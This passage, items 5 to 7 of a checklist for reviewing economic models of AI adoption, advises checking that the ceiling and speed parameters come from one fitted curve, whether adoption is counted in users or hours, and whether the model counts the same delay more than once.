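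5. Which ceiling goes with the speed? Both should come from the same fitted curve. If the modeler changed the ceiling afterward, the speed needs refitting.
6. Does the rate count heads or hours? If it counts heads, look for a separate estimate of how much of each user's work involves AI, and check that this estimate can grow.
7. Does the same delay appear anywhere else? Look in the definition of the automatable share, the fraction of tasks worth automating, the costs of installing capital and any pause before productivity rises. Then set the adoption lag to zero and run the model again. If AI still takes decades to affect output, another part of the model already contains a delay, and the modeler should explain how the two differ.
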